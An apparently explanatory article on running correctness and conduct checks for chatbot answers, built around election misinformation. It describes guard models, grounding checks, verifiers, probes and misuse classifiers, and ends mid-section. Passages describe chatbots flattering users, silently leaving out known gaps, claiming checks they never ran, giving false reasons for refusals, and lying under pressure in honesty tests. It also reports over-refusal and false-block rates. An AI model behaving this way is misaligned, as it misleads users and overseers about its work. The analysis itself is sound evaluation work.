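# Separate or joint checks for truth and harm in AI model outputs

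## What correctness checks and conduct checks look for

Companies that offer language models to the public generally hold the models' answers to two standards, one about truth and one about harm. A *correctness check* tests whether an answer's claims are true, or whether a given source supports them. A *conduct check* tests whether an answer breaks a rule about harm or behaviour, whether or not the answer is true. In a *layered design*, the company runs one or both checks in a component outside the model that wrote the answer. In *integrated training*, the company trains the answering model itself to meet both standards, so the product needs no outside component at run time. A company may combine the two approaches. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), and also tests and monitors them by other means.

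"Separate" covers several arrangements here. The two checks may be different pieces of software, or they may share one model but run as two judging calls, each with its own instructions. During training, they may supply two scores or a single blended one. They may also have different *owners*. A check's owner is the team or person who sets its threshold, answers for its errors and can stop a release over it.

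Suppose a voter in Michigan asks a chatbot for the last day to register, and the chatbot gives a date one week too late. The reply is short and polite, and it doesn't mention weapons, crime or sex. The voter relies on it and misses the deadline. A similar error occurred in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to an NPR report described in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Two years earlier, CDT (2024) found incorrect registration deadlines among the answers of five chatbots. Which of the two checks should stop such an answer?

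### Four combinations of truth and harm

An answer can be true or false and harmful or harmless, and all four combinations occur.

| Answer | True? | Harmful? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right registration deadline, with a link to the state election office | Yes | No | Release it |
| The wrong opening year for a local bridge, in reply to a trivia question | No | No | Correct it |
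| A working recipe for a nerve agent, or a private person's home address | Yes | Yes | Withhold it |
| A registration deadline one week too late | No | Yes | Correct it, or send the voter to the official source |

Harmless falsehoods are common even on a subject as sensitive as voting. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, while 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. So more than half of the faulty answers contained only errors that the researchers did not expect to keep anyone from voting. A company that treats every factual error as a harm would give all the faulty answers the same urgency.

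A correctness check alone will miss some harmful answers because an answer can be both true and harmful. A nerve-agent recipe that works scores higher for accuracy than one that doesn't, and a fact-checker has no grounds to reject an answer that publishes someone's real address.

Correcting the facts fixes only some of the answers in the table's bottom row, which are both false and in breach of a rule. In the Michigan case the harm comes from the falsehood, so putting in the right date removes it. Correcting a mistake in a nerve-agent recipe, however, makes the answer more harmful. A pipeline that automatically sends inaccurate answers back for revision therefore has to identify why an answer is bad before trying to repair it. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly separates "execution errors", such as a wrong medication dosage or a damaging falsehood about a person, from "harmful instructions", where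 the model would do harm simply by following the request. The remedies are care with facts and open uncertainty for execution errors, and refusal or a safer partial answer for harmful instructions.

Human raters can judge accuracy and harm separately, though they find the two correlated. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, had election officials and other experts rate 130 answers separately for accuracy and harmfulness. Majorities of the raters called about half of the answers inaccurate, and the panel deemed 40% harmful. Errors about eligibility, polling places and identification contributed to the harm ratings. One answer that the raters unanimously called harmful stated that no voting precinct existed for a real, majority-Black Philadelphia zip code.

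### What each check needs as input

A correctness check needs evidence to compare the answer with, either facts about the world or a source text. For voting rules, the evidence must also fit the place and date. Registration deadlines differ between states and change with each election cycle, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out, so a date that was right two years ago may now keep someone from voting.

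In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six chatbots on ordinary voter questions. Before grading, researchers wrote a full answer to each question from official sources, then looked for recent lawsuits and changes in the law. The search for legal changes mattered in Arizona, where a voter in 2026 has five *calendar* days after Election Day to fix a mismatched ballot signature. Five of the six chatbots gave the older limit of five business days, which a checker using the old statute would have marked correct.

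Truth also differs from *groundedness*, the degree to which the source text supplied with an answer supports it, because the source may be wrong. If a retrieval system fetches an outdated county web page from 2024, the chatbot can repeat the page's deadline and get a perfect groundedness score.

A conduct check needs a written policy and the context of the request. Many companies run it with a *guard model*, a model trained to label prompts or answers as acceptable or not. One example is Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives a template in which the developer fills in the list of forbidden categories, the user's message and the chatbot's answer. The guard model then returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of any categories violated. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions to suit their own product. When the guard model judges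 an answer, the template must include the user's message, because "Yes, that's fine" may be harmless after a question about parking but is dangerous after a question about mixing bleach with ammonia.

The template has no field for a source document or today's date, which matters a great deal for elections but not for most of the policy.

A company can also use an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to grade another model's answer against stated criteria. Such a judge can take the evidence, the policy and the conversation together and return verdicts on both correctness and conduct at once. However, joint grading may produce a *halo effect*, in which the judge's assessment of one quality affects its scores for others. For example, it may give a courteous and harmless reply a higher accuracy score than the reply deserves.

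### Conduct rules that turn on facts

Llama Guard 4 has fourteen hazard categories, and a reader can judge many of them from the conversation alone. For example, they can recognise a reply that encourages an assault without looking anything up. The elections category requires checking facts. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, using Meta's wording, lists it as covering answers with "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including the time, place or manner of voting. Such an answer only has to be false to violate the category, whereas a defamatory answer must be both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

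Other categories depend on facts less explicitly. The specialized advice category includes replies that present dangerous activities as safe, so a judge has to know whether the activity is dangerous. The privacy category covers sensitive information that is "nonpublic", and whether information is public depends on facts outside the conversation. Whether a passage violates intellectual property rights may depend on who owns it.

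Meta acknowledges the problem in the limitations on the same page, where it writes that some categories, such as defamation, intellectual property and elections, "may require factual, up-to-date knowledge to be evaluated fully". It recommends more complex systems for products that are highly sensitive to these hazards, and calls Llama Guard 4 a good baseline for generic products. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's card for the previous version, has nearly the same wording. Retraining the classifier did not remove the difficulty, and there is little reason to think it could, since a state legislature can change a deadline after training ends.

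Such a guard model can check the date in the Michigan answer only against what it learned in training. A date one week late looks much like the right one, so the guard model will plausibly pass it. It could also flag a correct answer because the law changed after training. The published scores are averages over categories, so they don't show how often either error happens for elections.

The correctness check should stop the wrong deadline because the date is false, and a conduct check that follows Meta's policy should stop it because the policy forbids false voting information. But only a component with current evidence can do so reliably, and a standard guard model has none. A sensible reading is that the conduct policy identifies the answer as one that must not be false, and the correctness check supplies the correct date. Someone has to write that dependency down. Otherwise the voter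 can still get the wrong date, because the conduct team can assume its elections category covers the answer while the correctness team assumes elections are a policy matter.

The elections rule also sets no minimum for how serious an error must be. Nevada introduced same-day registration in 2019. A chatbot that said 2018 would break the rule as written, and so would one that led voters to register too late.

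### Failures that fit neither check

Some bad answers contain no false claim about the world and break no ordinary rule about harm.

- **Flattery.** A user shows the chatbot a weak plan for a voter-registration drive, and the chatbot calls it excellent. "Excellent" is hard to fact-check, and praise is on nobody's list of hazards.
- **Leaving out a known obstacle.** A user asks for a table of registration deadlines in all fifty states. Two state websites fail to load, and the chatbot hands over forty-eight rows without a remark. Every row may be right.
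- **Claiming work that was not done.** The chatbot adds that it compared each date with the state's own website, when it opened none of them. The dates may again be right. The false claim is about the chatbot's own actions, and the evidence against it is in the log of those actions, which a fact-checker working from election law would never open.
- **A false reason for a refusal.** The company has told the chatbot not to discuss candidates. The chatbot replies that it has no information about them.

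Developers have standards for these cases. OpenAI tells its models to be explicit when they cannot fulfil an instruction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, criticises "empty validation" and forbids the model to hand in deliberately poor work while implying that it is the best it can do. It also lets the model withhold its reasons for declining as long as it is open about declining, a standard that rules out inventing a reason.

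Omissions are the hardest of these to grade, because someone must decide what a complete answer contains. De la Fuente and colleagues coded them separately, as answers that are correct at their core but could still leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. In one case, from Utah, mail ballots ask for four identifying digits, but officials can fall back on the voter's signature if the digits are missing. When asked directly about that rule, chatbots mentioned the fallback in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and 4 of those explained the fallback. The chatbots could evidently often supply the information, but they left it out of most of the broader answers.

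### Honesty and truth

Most of these failures involve a gap between what the model tells the user and the information it has available. They are failures of honesty, which is a different standard from truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, which a tester can check against the world, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes, which requires the tester to find out what the system believes.

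The false Michigan answer could be an honest mistake or a lie. It is an honest mistake if the model learned an old deadline and repeats it. It is a lie if the model gives the right date when asked neutrally but a later one when a campaign's instructions push it to. A correctness check returns the same verdict in both cases, and the voter is harmed equally. But fixing the mistake requires better sources, while fixing the lie requires a change in training or instructions.

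Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the idea into a measurement. Each test item has a proposition with a known true value *T*. The testers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms to establish its belief *B*, with two further indirect questions when the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. They also put the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by having it write publicity for a client, and record its statement *S*. An LLM judge extracts the values and a program compares them:

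- the model is *accurate* when *B* = *T*;
- the model *lies* when *S* ≠ *B*;
- a correctness check on the final answer compares only *S* with *T*.

A model with a false belief can even lie its way to a true statement, and the correctness check would pass it.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the particular scores are out of date, but the result is good evidence that accuracy scores cannot replace honesty scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty on a similar test. Two features of the MASK score limit its use in a pipeline. It counts only explicit falsehoods, so the forty-eight-row table would pass. It also doesn't count an evasive reply as a lie, so a model can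 raise its score by dodging the question, which is little help to a person who needs a date.

Researchers and developers also disagree over whose statements count. Some MASK items have the model lie to its own user, and others have it write material that could deceive somebody else. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to the model's sincere, first-person assertions. A persuasive essay written on request is not a lie under those rules, and Anthropic's harm-avoidance principles govern whether the model should help a user deceive a third party. So at Anthropic, a conduct check would cover part of what Ren and colleagues score as dishonesty. Anthropic also calls a model "truthful" if it asserts only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues call "honest". An auditor comparing two companies' honesty figures should first find out which definition each company uses.

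*Honesty and Its Limits*, a philosophy paper by Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), moves the concept of honesty further from truth. It argues that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate. In an example the paper borrows, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she was out with him the night before. On this account, a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest by telling the listener less than the exchange requires, which fits the omission cases well. It also makes a check harder to build, because how much an exchange requires depends on the speaker's role, and the paper considers the social role of AI systems still underspecified. The paper also holds that honesty applies only to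 systems that are appropriate to treat as persons.

A more practical objection is that testers often cannot tell what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" in such cases. Evans and colleagues add that a system rewarded both for honesty and for stating some falsehood has an incentive to believe the falsehood. Both points favour routinely checking every answer for truth and leaving honesty to dedicated tests before release.

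### Refusal and abstention

A chatbot can decline for two unrelated reasons. A *refusal* declines because answering would break a rule. An *abstention* declines because the model does not know. The first belongs to the conduct standard and the second to the correctness standard, and *Alignment for Honesty* treats → 

admissions of ignorance as part of honesty itself. The focus of *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) is the boundary of what a model knows, on the hypothesis that a model which answers a general-knowledge question wrongly is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief.

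Surveys often count correctness and conduct failures together. Gardner reported that 32% of Spanish-language voting answers were "a refusal, an error or no answer", against 14% for the same questions in English. An auditor can tell from these figures that Spanish speakers got less help, but not what to fix. The cause could be a conduct rule that triggers too readily on Spanish text, which its owner should adjust, or a lack of Spanish sources, which someone should supply. Logging the reason for each non-answer would distinguish these cases, provided the logged reason is the real one.

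### Where a check can act and how it can err

During training, a company can score answers with a *reward model* so that the model being trained learns to produce higher-scoring ones. It can use separate reward models for truth and harm, or one for both. Once the product is running, a check can act on the user's prompt before the model answers, during generation (when the system can fetch evidence for the model to use), or on the finished answer before the user receives it.

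A conduct check can block a request for a nerve-agent recipe from the prompt alone, but a correctness check needs an answer to test. A filter on the prompt can still recognise a voting question and send the user elsewhere. According to Angwin and colleagues, Anthropic announced a trial of such a filter in February 2024, with a pop-up that directed people asking about elections to a nonpartisan voting site. The pop-up did not appear for developers who reached the model through its programming interface.

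Filtering prompts stops a bad request before the model answers it, whereas filtering answers gives the model a chance to handle the request well. In some of Meta's internal tests, reported on a page that NVIDIA hosts, prompt filtering reduced violations more than answer filtering did, but it also raised refusals more.

Every check makes two kinds of error. A *false block* is an acceptable answer that the check wrongly stops, and a *miss* is a bad answer that it lets through. Making a check stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks. On Meta's English test set, Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the acceptable ones.

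These rates depend on the test set as well as the check. Meta originally reported that Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of violating English answers, with 4% false blocks. The later comparison with Llama Guard 4, on a different test set, implies that Llama Guard 3 caught about 65%, with about 14% false blocks. An owner who relies on the published figure without testing the check on the product's own traffic may misjudge the miss rate by a factor of five.

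Results also depend on what share of the answers are bad. If 10 out of 1,000 answers are bad, a check with Llama Guard 4's English rates stops about 7 of them, misses 3, and wrongly blocks about 109 good ones. Companies often respond with a *cascade*, in which a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and passes only the suspicious cases to one that uses more. The second check can release most of the 109 good answers, but it can't catch the 3 missed ones because they never reach it.

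## Building a correctness check

A chatbot's answer often mixes true and false statements, so most correctness checks judge it one claim at a time. The check splits the answer into claims, finds or receives evidence, scores how well the evidence supports each claim, and acts on claims that score below a threshold. In a layered design, this usually happens after the answer is complete.

### Splitting the answer into claims

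Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that online registration closes on October 26 and that the form asks for a driver's licence number. The real deadline is a week earlier, but the form does ask for the number. A scorer that scores the answer as a whole may miss the error because the rest is correct. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) found that a claim-by-claim system beat whole-answer scorers mainly by catching more of the faulty answers, probably including some that were only partly wrong.

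The splitter can be a set of grammatical rules or a language model with instructions, and either can distort the answer before checking begins. *MedScore* (2025) examined how FActScore, the tool that popularised splitting and verifying, handled medical answers. Some of the claims FActScore extracted were impossible to verify, incomplete or redundant. For example, a splitter might reduce "if the fever lasts more than three days, see a doctor" to "see a doctor", which loses the condition.

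*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of claims also changes the result. An answer with one false claim and three true ones is 75% accurate, but its score rises to 88% if the splitter divides the same true content into seven claims.

Splitting text into too few claims causes a checker to accept some unsupported statements and reject some supported ones. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes compound claims that passed when the evidence supported only part of them. In a test by Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), reported in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the splitter kept "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as a single claim. The source gave the possible prison term but no arrest date, and the verifier scored the whole claim at 0.00.

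### Scoring support and setting a threshold

Mulakkayala and colleagues ran the full procedure on RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported passages in answers that models wrote from source documents. The verifier, a language model called Qwen-2.5-32B, reads each claim with the source and answers yes or no. The support score uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

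support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The score is useful for ranking claims, but it doesn't mean that the source supports three-quarters of the claims with that score.

A claim passed if it scored at least 0.50. The results for 6,921 claims show the effect of other thresholds. Of these claims, 1,206 overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked as unsupported.

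| Lowest score that passes | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 14% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 39% |

Only about 18% of the claims scored between 0.10 and 0.90. The verifier made most of its mistakes with high confidence, so adjusting the threshold can't remove them. The right threshold also depends on the task. At a threshold of 0.50, the verifier sent 50% of the claims in question-answering replies to repair, compared with 34% of those in summaries.

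Training a verifier for the job can help more. *SIRIN* (2026) compared detectors on RAGTruth by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random sound one (0.5 is chance). Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores from 0.64–0.79 to 0.92–0.94, depending on the task. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.82 to 0.89 without special training. Some of the trained model's lead may come from familiarity with this kind of test.

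### Acting on an unsupported claim

A pipeline can block the whole answer, show a warning, or repair the faulty claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three kinds of repair on 916 answers that a detector had flagged: deleting each unsupported claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. Before accepting new text, their pipeline checked it for numbers, dates and names absent from the source and ran the verifier again. It accepted rewrites for only 913 of the 3,014 claims and replaced or deleted the others.

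According to the main LLM judge, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting by 28. But deletion kept 64% of the text, while rewriting kept 80%. Deletion also had the larger effect under two other judges, but the size of the effect varied by judge, and under one the reductions were only 4 and 2 points.

These scores reward a system for saying less. A voter who asks for a deadline gets nothing useful from an answer with the deadline deleted. Replacing a claim can also go wrong, even when the new sentence is fully grounded in the source. In one restaurant description, the pipeline replaced a claim about the "classy and casual" ambiance with a complaint from the source about the menu. Because a rewrite is also new text, it matters whether it happens before or after the conduct check.

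### Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a ready-made check through Bedrock, its platform for building applications on language models. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the check needs a source, the user's question and the finished answer. The check returns a grounding score, which measures whether the source supports the answer, and a relevance score, which measures whether the answer addresses the question.

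In AWS's example, the source is "London is the capital of UK. Tokyo is the capital of Japan." The user asks for the capital of Japan.

| Answer | Grounding | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | High | High |
| The capital of Japan is London | Low | High |
| The capital of UK is London | High | Low |
| It is raining outside | Low | Low |

A check with only a grounding score would release the third answer, which is true but useless to this user.

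The customer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. Bedrock doesn't accept 1, because that would block everything. If an answer scores below either threshold, Bedrock blocks it or, if the customer prefers, only reports the problem. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) demonstrates this with a list of bank fees and thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance. One answer failed on grounding because it gave a transaction charge for credit cards, for which the list mentioned only a late-payment charge. Another failed on relevance because it gave the monthly account fee when the user had asked about transaction charges.

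Bedrock has two versions of the check, which differ in how they treat reasonable inferences. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, even a sound inference or a conversational phrase. If an election page says that registration closes 15 days before the election on November 3, the Classic tier would mark down a chatbot for correctly answering "October 19". The Standard tier supports answers that contain reasoning or conversation, and scores differently worded versions of the same answer more consistently.

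Classic is the default tier. For conversational and reasoning uses on the Standard tier, AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7, and it advises customers to retest their thresholds if they change tiers. If an owner updates a Standard guardrail without specifying the tier again, the guardrail reverts to Classic and may produce more false blocks even though its thresholds haven't changed.

Bedrock also treats an answer as relevant if any one chunk of it is relevant. If the application streams its answers, the user may read an irrelevant one before the verdict arrives. The source labels affect which text Bedrock's other filters check, which matters for combining verdicts.

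AWS said in 2024 that the check filtered over 75% of hallucinated responses in summaries and in answers based on retrieved documents. AWS gave no rate of false blocks with that figure, so a buyer can't tell how many good answers the check also blocks.

### Microsoft's groundedness detection

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar check in the Azure AI Content Safety service. The fast "Non-Reasoning" mode returns a grounded or ungrounded verdict and suits live applications. The reasoning mode explains why it flagged each unsupported segment, which helps developers find the cause. It takes longer and costs extra, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*.

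The customer also chooses a medical or generic setting and specifies whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question. The medical setting adjusts the detector's sensitivity and corrections to medical and scientific language. Microsoft has optimised the service for English.

An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites the unsupported text to match the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service returns "The interest rate is 4.5%."

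The correction fixes the number but drops the date. A customer who asks the same question in December 2026 would get a figure more than two years old, presented as current.

### What groundedness cannot establish

An outdated election page causes the same problem, because a false answer that repeats the page's old deadline passes the check. If a chatbot gives the new deadline, the check flags its true answer for contradicting the page. A service that corrects flagged answers automatically could then replace the right date with the wrong one.

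This follows from the definition of groundedness, so a better verifier wouldn't solve it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) counts a claim as unsupported if the document doesn't back it, even when the claim is true. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft has cautioned that its correction tool doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy. Microsoft also advises customers to keep their sources accurate and current. For an election chatbot, that means recording the date of every page and removing pages from earlier cycles.

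### Checking without a supplied source

The checker can **search the web** for its own evidence. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems on two sets of long answers. The paper's own system, also called EAVer, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low and reuses what it finds. It made about 3 searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for the older systems.

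The best version of EAVer had a macro-F1 of 73% on the first set and 74% on the second. Macro-F1 averages a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims, so the more common kind doesn't dominate the score. The older systems scored between 61% and 71%. EAVer still passed 42% of the unsupported claims in the first set and 36% in the second.

A checker can find the right page and still take the wrong fact from it. Einstein, for example, received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, and the two years are easy to confuse on a page that mentions both. *Distill and Align* also warns that evidence from the wrong period can lead to wrong verdicts on time-sensitive claims. For example, a search for a registration deadline could well return the page from the last election.

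**Agreement across repeated samples.** A model that is making something up will often make up something different the next time. The checker therefore has the model answer the same question several times and measures how many of the new answers support each claim in the original. For a claim *s* and *m* new answers *y*, the score is the average support:

score(*s*) = (1/*m*) × [support(*y*₁, *s*) + … + support(*yₘ*, *s*)]

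In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this method and more elaborate versions of it on biographies and on facts about science and geography. The best scorer for each model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, and the simple average was always the best or within 0.01 of the best. Using more than five new answers helped very little.

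The method fails when the model is consistently wrong. A model that learned an old registration deadline may repeat it in every sample and get a perfect score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews evidence that models make such confident errors and argues that the information needed to recognise them is often missing even from the model's internal state.

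A **probe** is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest kind estimates the probability of an error at each word as σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe has features of both layered and integrated designs because it runs inside the answering model. It uses almost no extra compute, but a company that uses the model only through a programming interface usually can't see the activations.

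In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method based on agreement between samples. When the system abstained every time the probe flagged a problem, achieving a meaningful drop in errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

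Other results are weaker. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on one set of trivia questions and got an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other sets, using models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's confidence in its own output detected errors better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues found that probes did better on long answers, perhaps because they trained on about 25,000 labelled samples, most of them long. A company that wants a probe should train and test it on answers like those its model gives.

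Some subjects have rules precise enough to write as logic. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks compare an answer with a policy that the customer defines, and can explain the verdict. For example, a policy might state that online registration must happen at least 15 days before the election. If the election is on November 3, the check can prove that an answer allowing online registration on October 26 contradicts the policy.

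The proof is reliable only if the policy is correct. If the law changes and nobody edits the rule, the check will prove that answers comply with the old law. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that results depend on how well the customer defines the policy, and introduces tools for improving it. A general accuracy figure would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in a particular product, so the owner has to test the policy on real questions.

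### How often verifiers flag sound answers

Current verifiers wrongly flag between about 10% and 27% of sound material in the tests below. The rows count different things (claims, whole answers, or names and dates), so their rates can't be used to rank the methods.

| Checker | Test | Bad items missed | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with a source (Do Rosario and Atef) | 495 claims | 14% | 27% |
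| Jev, a low-cost verifier that writes no text (Do Rosario and Atef) | The same 495 claims | 23% | 18% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, with a source (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | 6,921 RAGTruth claims | 14% | 27% |
| Trained Llama-2-13B, with a source (Mulakkayala and colleagues) | 2,700 whole RAGTruth answers | 22% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search (Obeso and colleagues) | Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors | 19% | 16% |
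| Best probe on Llama-3.3-70B (Obeso and colleagues) | Names, dates and similar details in long answers | 28% | 10%, by choice of threshold |

The first row is the most informative because GPT-6 Astra is a recent and very capable model. Giving it more reasoning effort barely changed its score, but its instructions didn't allow it to write out any reasoning. Although do Rosario and Atef work for a vendor, CustomGPT.ai, they published their predictions, and the older Qwen model made errors at nearly the same rates on a different test.

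Some of these flags may be justified, since human annotators also overlook unsupported details. But when *FinGround* (2026) tested a verifier on financial answers, hedged wording such as "approximately" and "roughly" accounted for 52% of the false flags. An owner could reduce those by telling the verifier how much rounding to accept.

The more claims a sound answer contains, the more likely a verifier is to flag at least one by mistake. If it flags 27% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag something in 92% of sound answers with eight claims (1 − 0.73⁸). To keep that rate below 10%, it could flag only about 1.3% of sound claims. Real errors cluster a little, but Mulakkayala and colleagues' pipeline still edited 84% of the clean answers that reached its verifier.

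A detector screened whole answers first, so only 176 of the 1,757 clean answers reached that stage. The pipeline therefore edited about 8% of all clean answers, but it never repaired the 22% of faulty answers that the detector missed. The detector came from the best of five training runs, so a team with no measurements of its own should expect to flag at least one clean answer in ten.

Gardner found a 14% error rate for voting logistics. At that rate, a detector like this one would catch about 110 of the 140 faulty answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 86 sound ones. False flags outnumber correct ones once faulty answers become rare, as with a guard model.

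## Building a conduct check

Dangerous requests are rare, so even a conduct check with a low error rate can block more acceptable answers than dangerous ones. Companies therefore devote much of the development work to avoiding false blocks. They write a policy, generate and label examples of what it forbids and allows, train a classifier on them, use ordinary traffic to set its threshold, and run it for a while without blocking anything.

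Anthropic has described its Constitutional Classifiers in unusual detail. They guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The design is layered, since Anthropic trains the classifiers separately from the model that writes the answers.

### From a written policy to labelled examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. (This is separate from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the model itself should behave.) The chemical-weapons version restricts conversations about acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. A much longer list covers harmless subjects, such as water purification, food preservation and high-school chemistry. The harmless list marks the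 limits of the policy, and lengthening it was one of the changes that later reduced false blocks.

A language model then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, so the examples come with labels. A filter removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the training data as examples of harmful answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples so that the classifier learns the subject, not just the wording. Anthropic adds ordinary requests collected from contractors. When the policy changes, the company can generate new training data from the revised text without waiting for users to supply cases.

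Labels can apply to parts of a conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, split long sessions into separate requests, actions and explanations. A language model labelled each piece by answering a fixed series of policy questions, and left a piece unlabelled if uncertain answers led to conflicting verdicts. A harmful request followed by a refusal then produces one harmful piece and one harmless piece. A classifier that learns from such labels can flag the request without flagging the refusal.

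### Training the classifiers and setting the threshold

Anthropic's first design had two classifiers. The input classifier read only the user's request, and the output classifier read only the model's answer. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier scored how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, so it could stop an answer midway.

A system that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back, so one high score matters more than many low ones. The training reflected this by gradually replacing the current score with the highest score so far:

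*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × σ(*z*ₜ) + ω × max[σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z*ₜ)]

Here *z*ₜ is the raw score at token *t*, σ converts it to a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted misuse, the system released harmful text before stopping in 1.17% of cases.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most attempted misuse while staying under fixed limits on false blocks. The classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the rate of false blocks on ordinary multi-turn conversations. The limit was 5% on single requests and on a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

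Google DeepMind weighted the errors instead. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

loss = Σ(*w*ᵢ × errorᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ

The weight *w* was 50 for false flags on ordinary requests, 5 for misses, and 2 for false flags on legitimate cybersecurity questions. Wrongly flagging an extra 0.1% of ordinary requests therefore counted as much as missing an extra 1% of attacks. The effect of the low weight on cybersecurity questions is visible in the probe the team selected, which wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests but 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions. An overall false-block rate would hide how much more often security professionals' questions are wrongly flagged.

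An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, which prioritized catching misuse, refused about 44% of traffic. After the team expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and moved to a smaller model, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to computing costs. They also stopped 95% of attempted misuse in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model's own training.

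The 0.38% figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. It also applies to a policy on chemical weapons alone. The improved method had a false-block rate of about 1.74% with the constitution the prototype used, which covered the other weapons too. Users with chemistry questions saw a larger increase in refusals than others.

The last step before release is a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifier records verdicts on live traffic but users receive their answers as usual. The owner can count the flags and read a sample of them before the check affects users. Anthropic ran its 2026 system this way for a month, starting on 1 December 2025.

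A shadow deployment can't measure the miss rate unless someone also labels a sample of the traffic that passed. It also doesn't test whether blocking works. While testers were trying to break the prototype, a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

### Reading the answer together with the request

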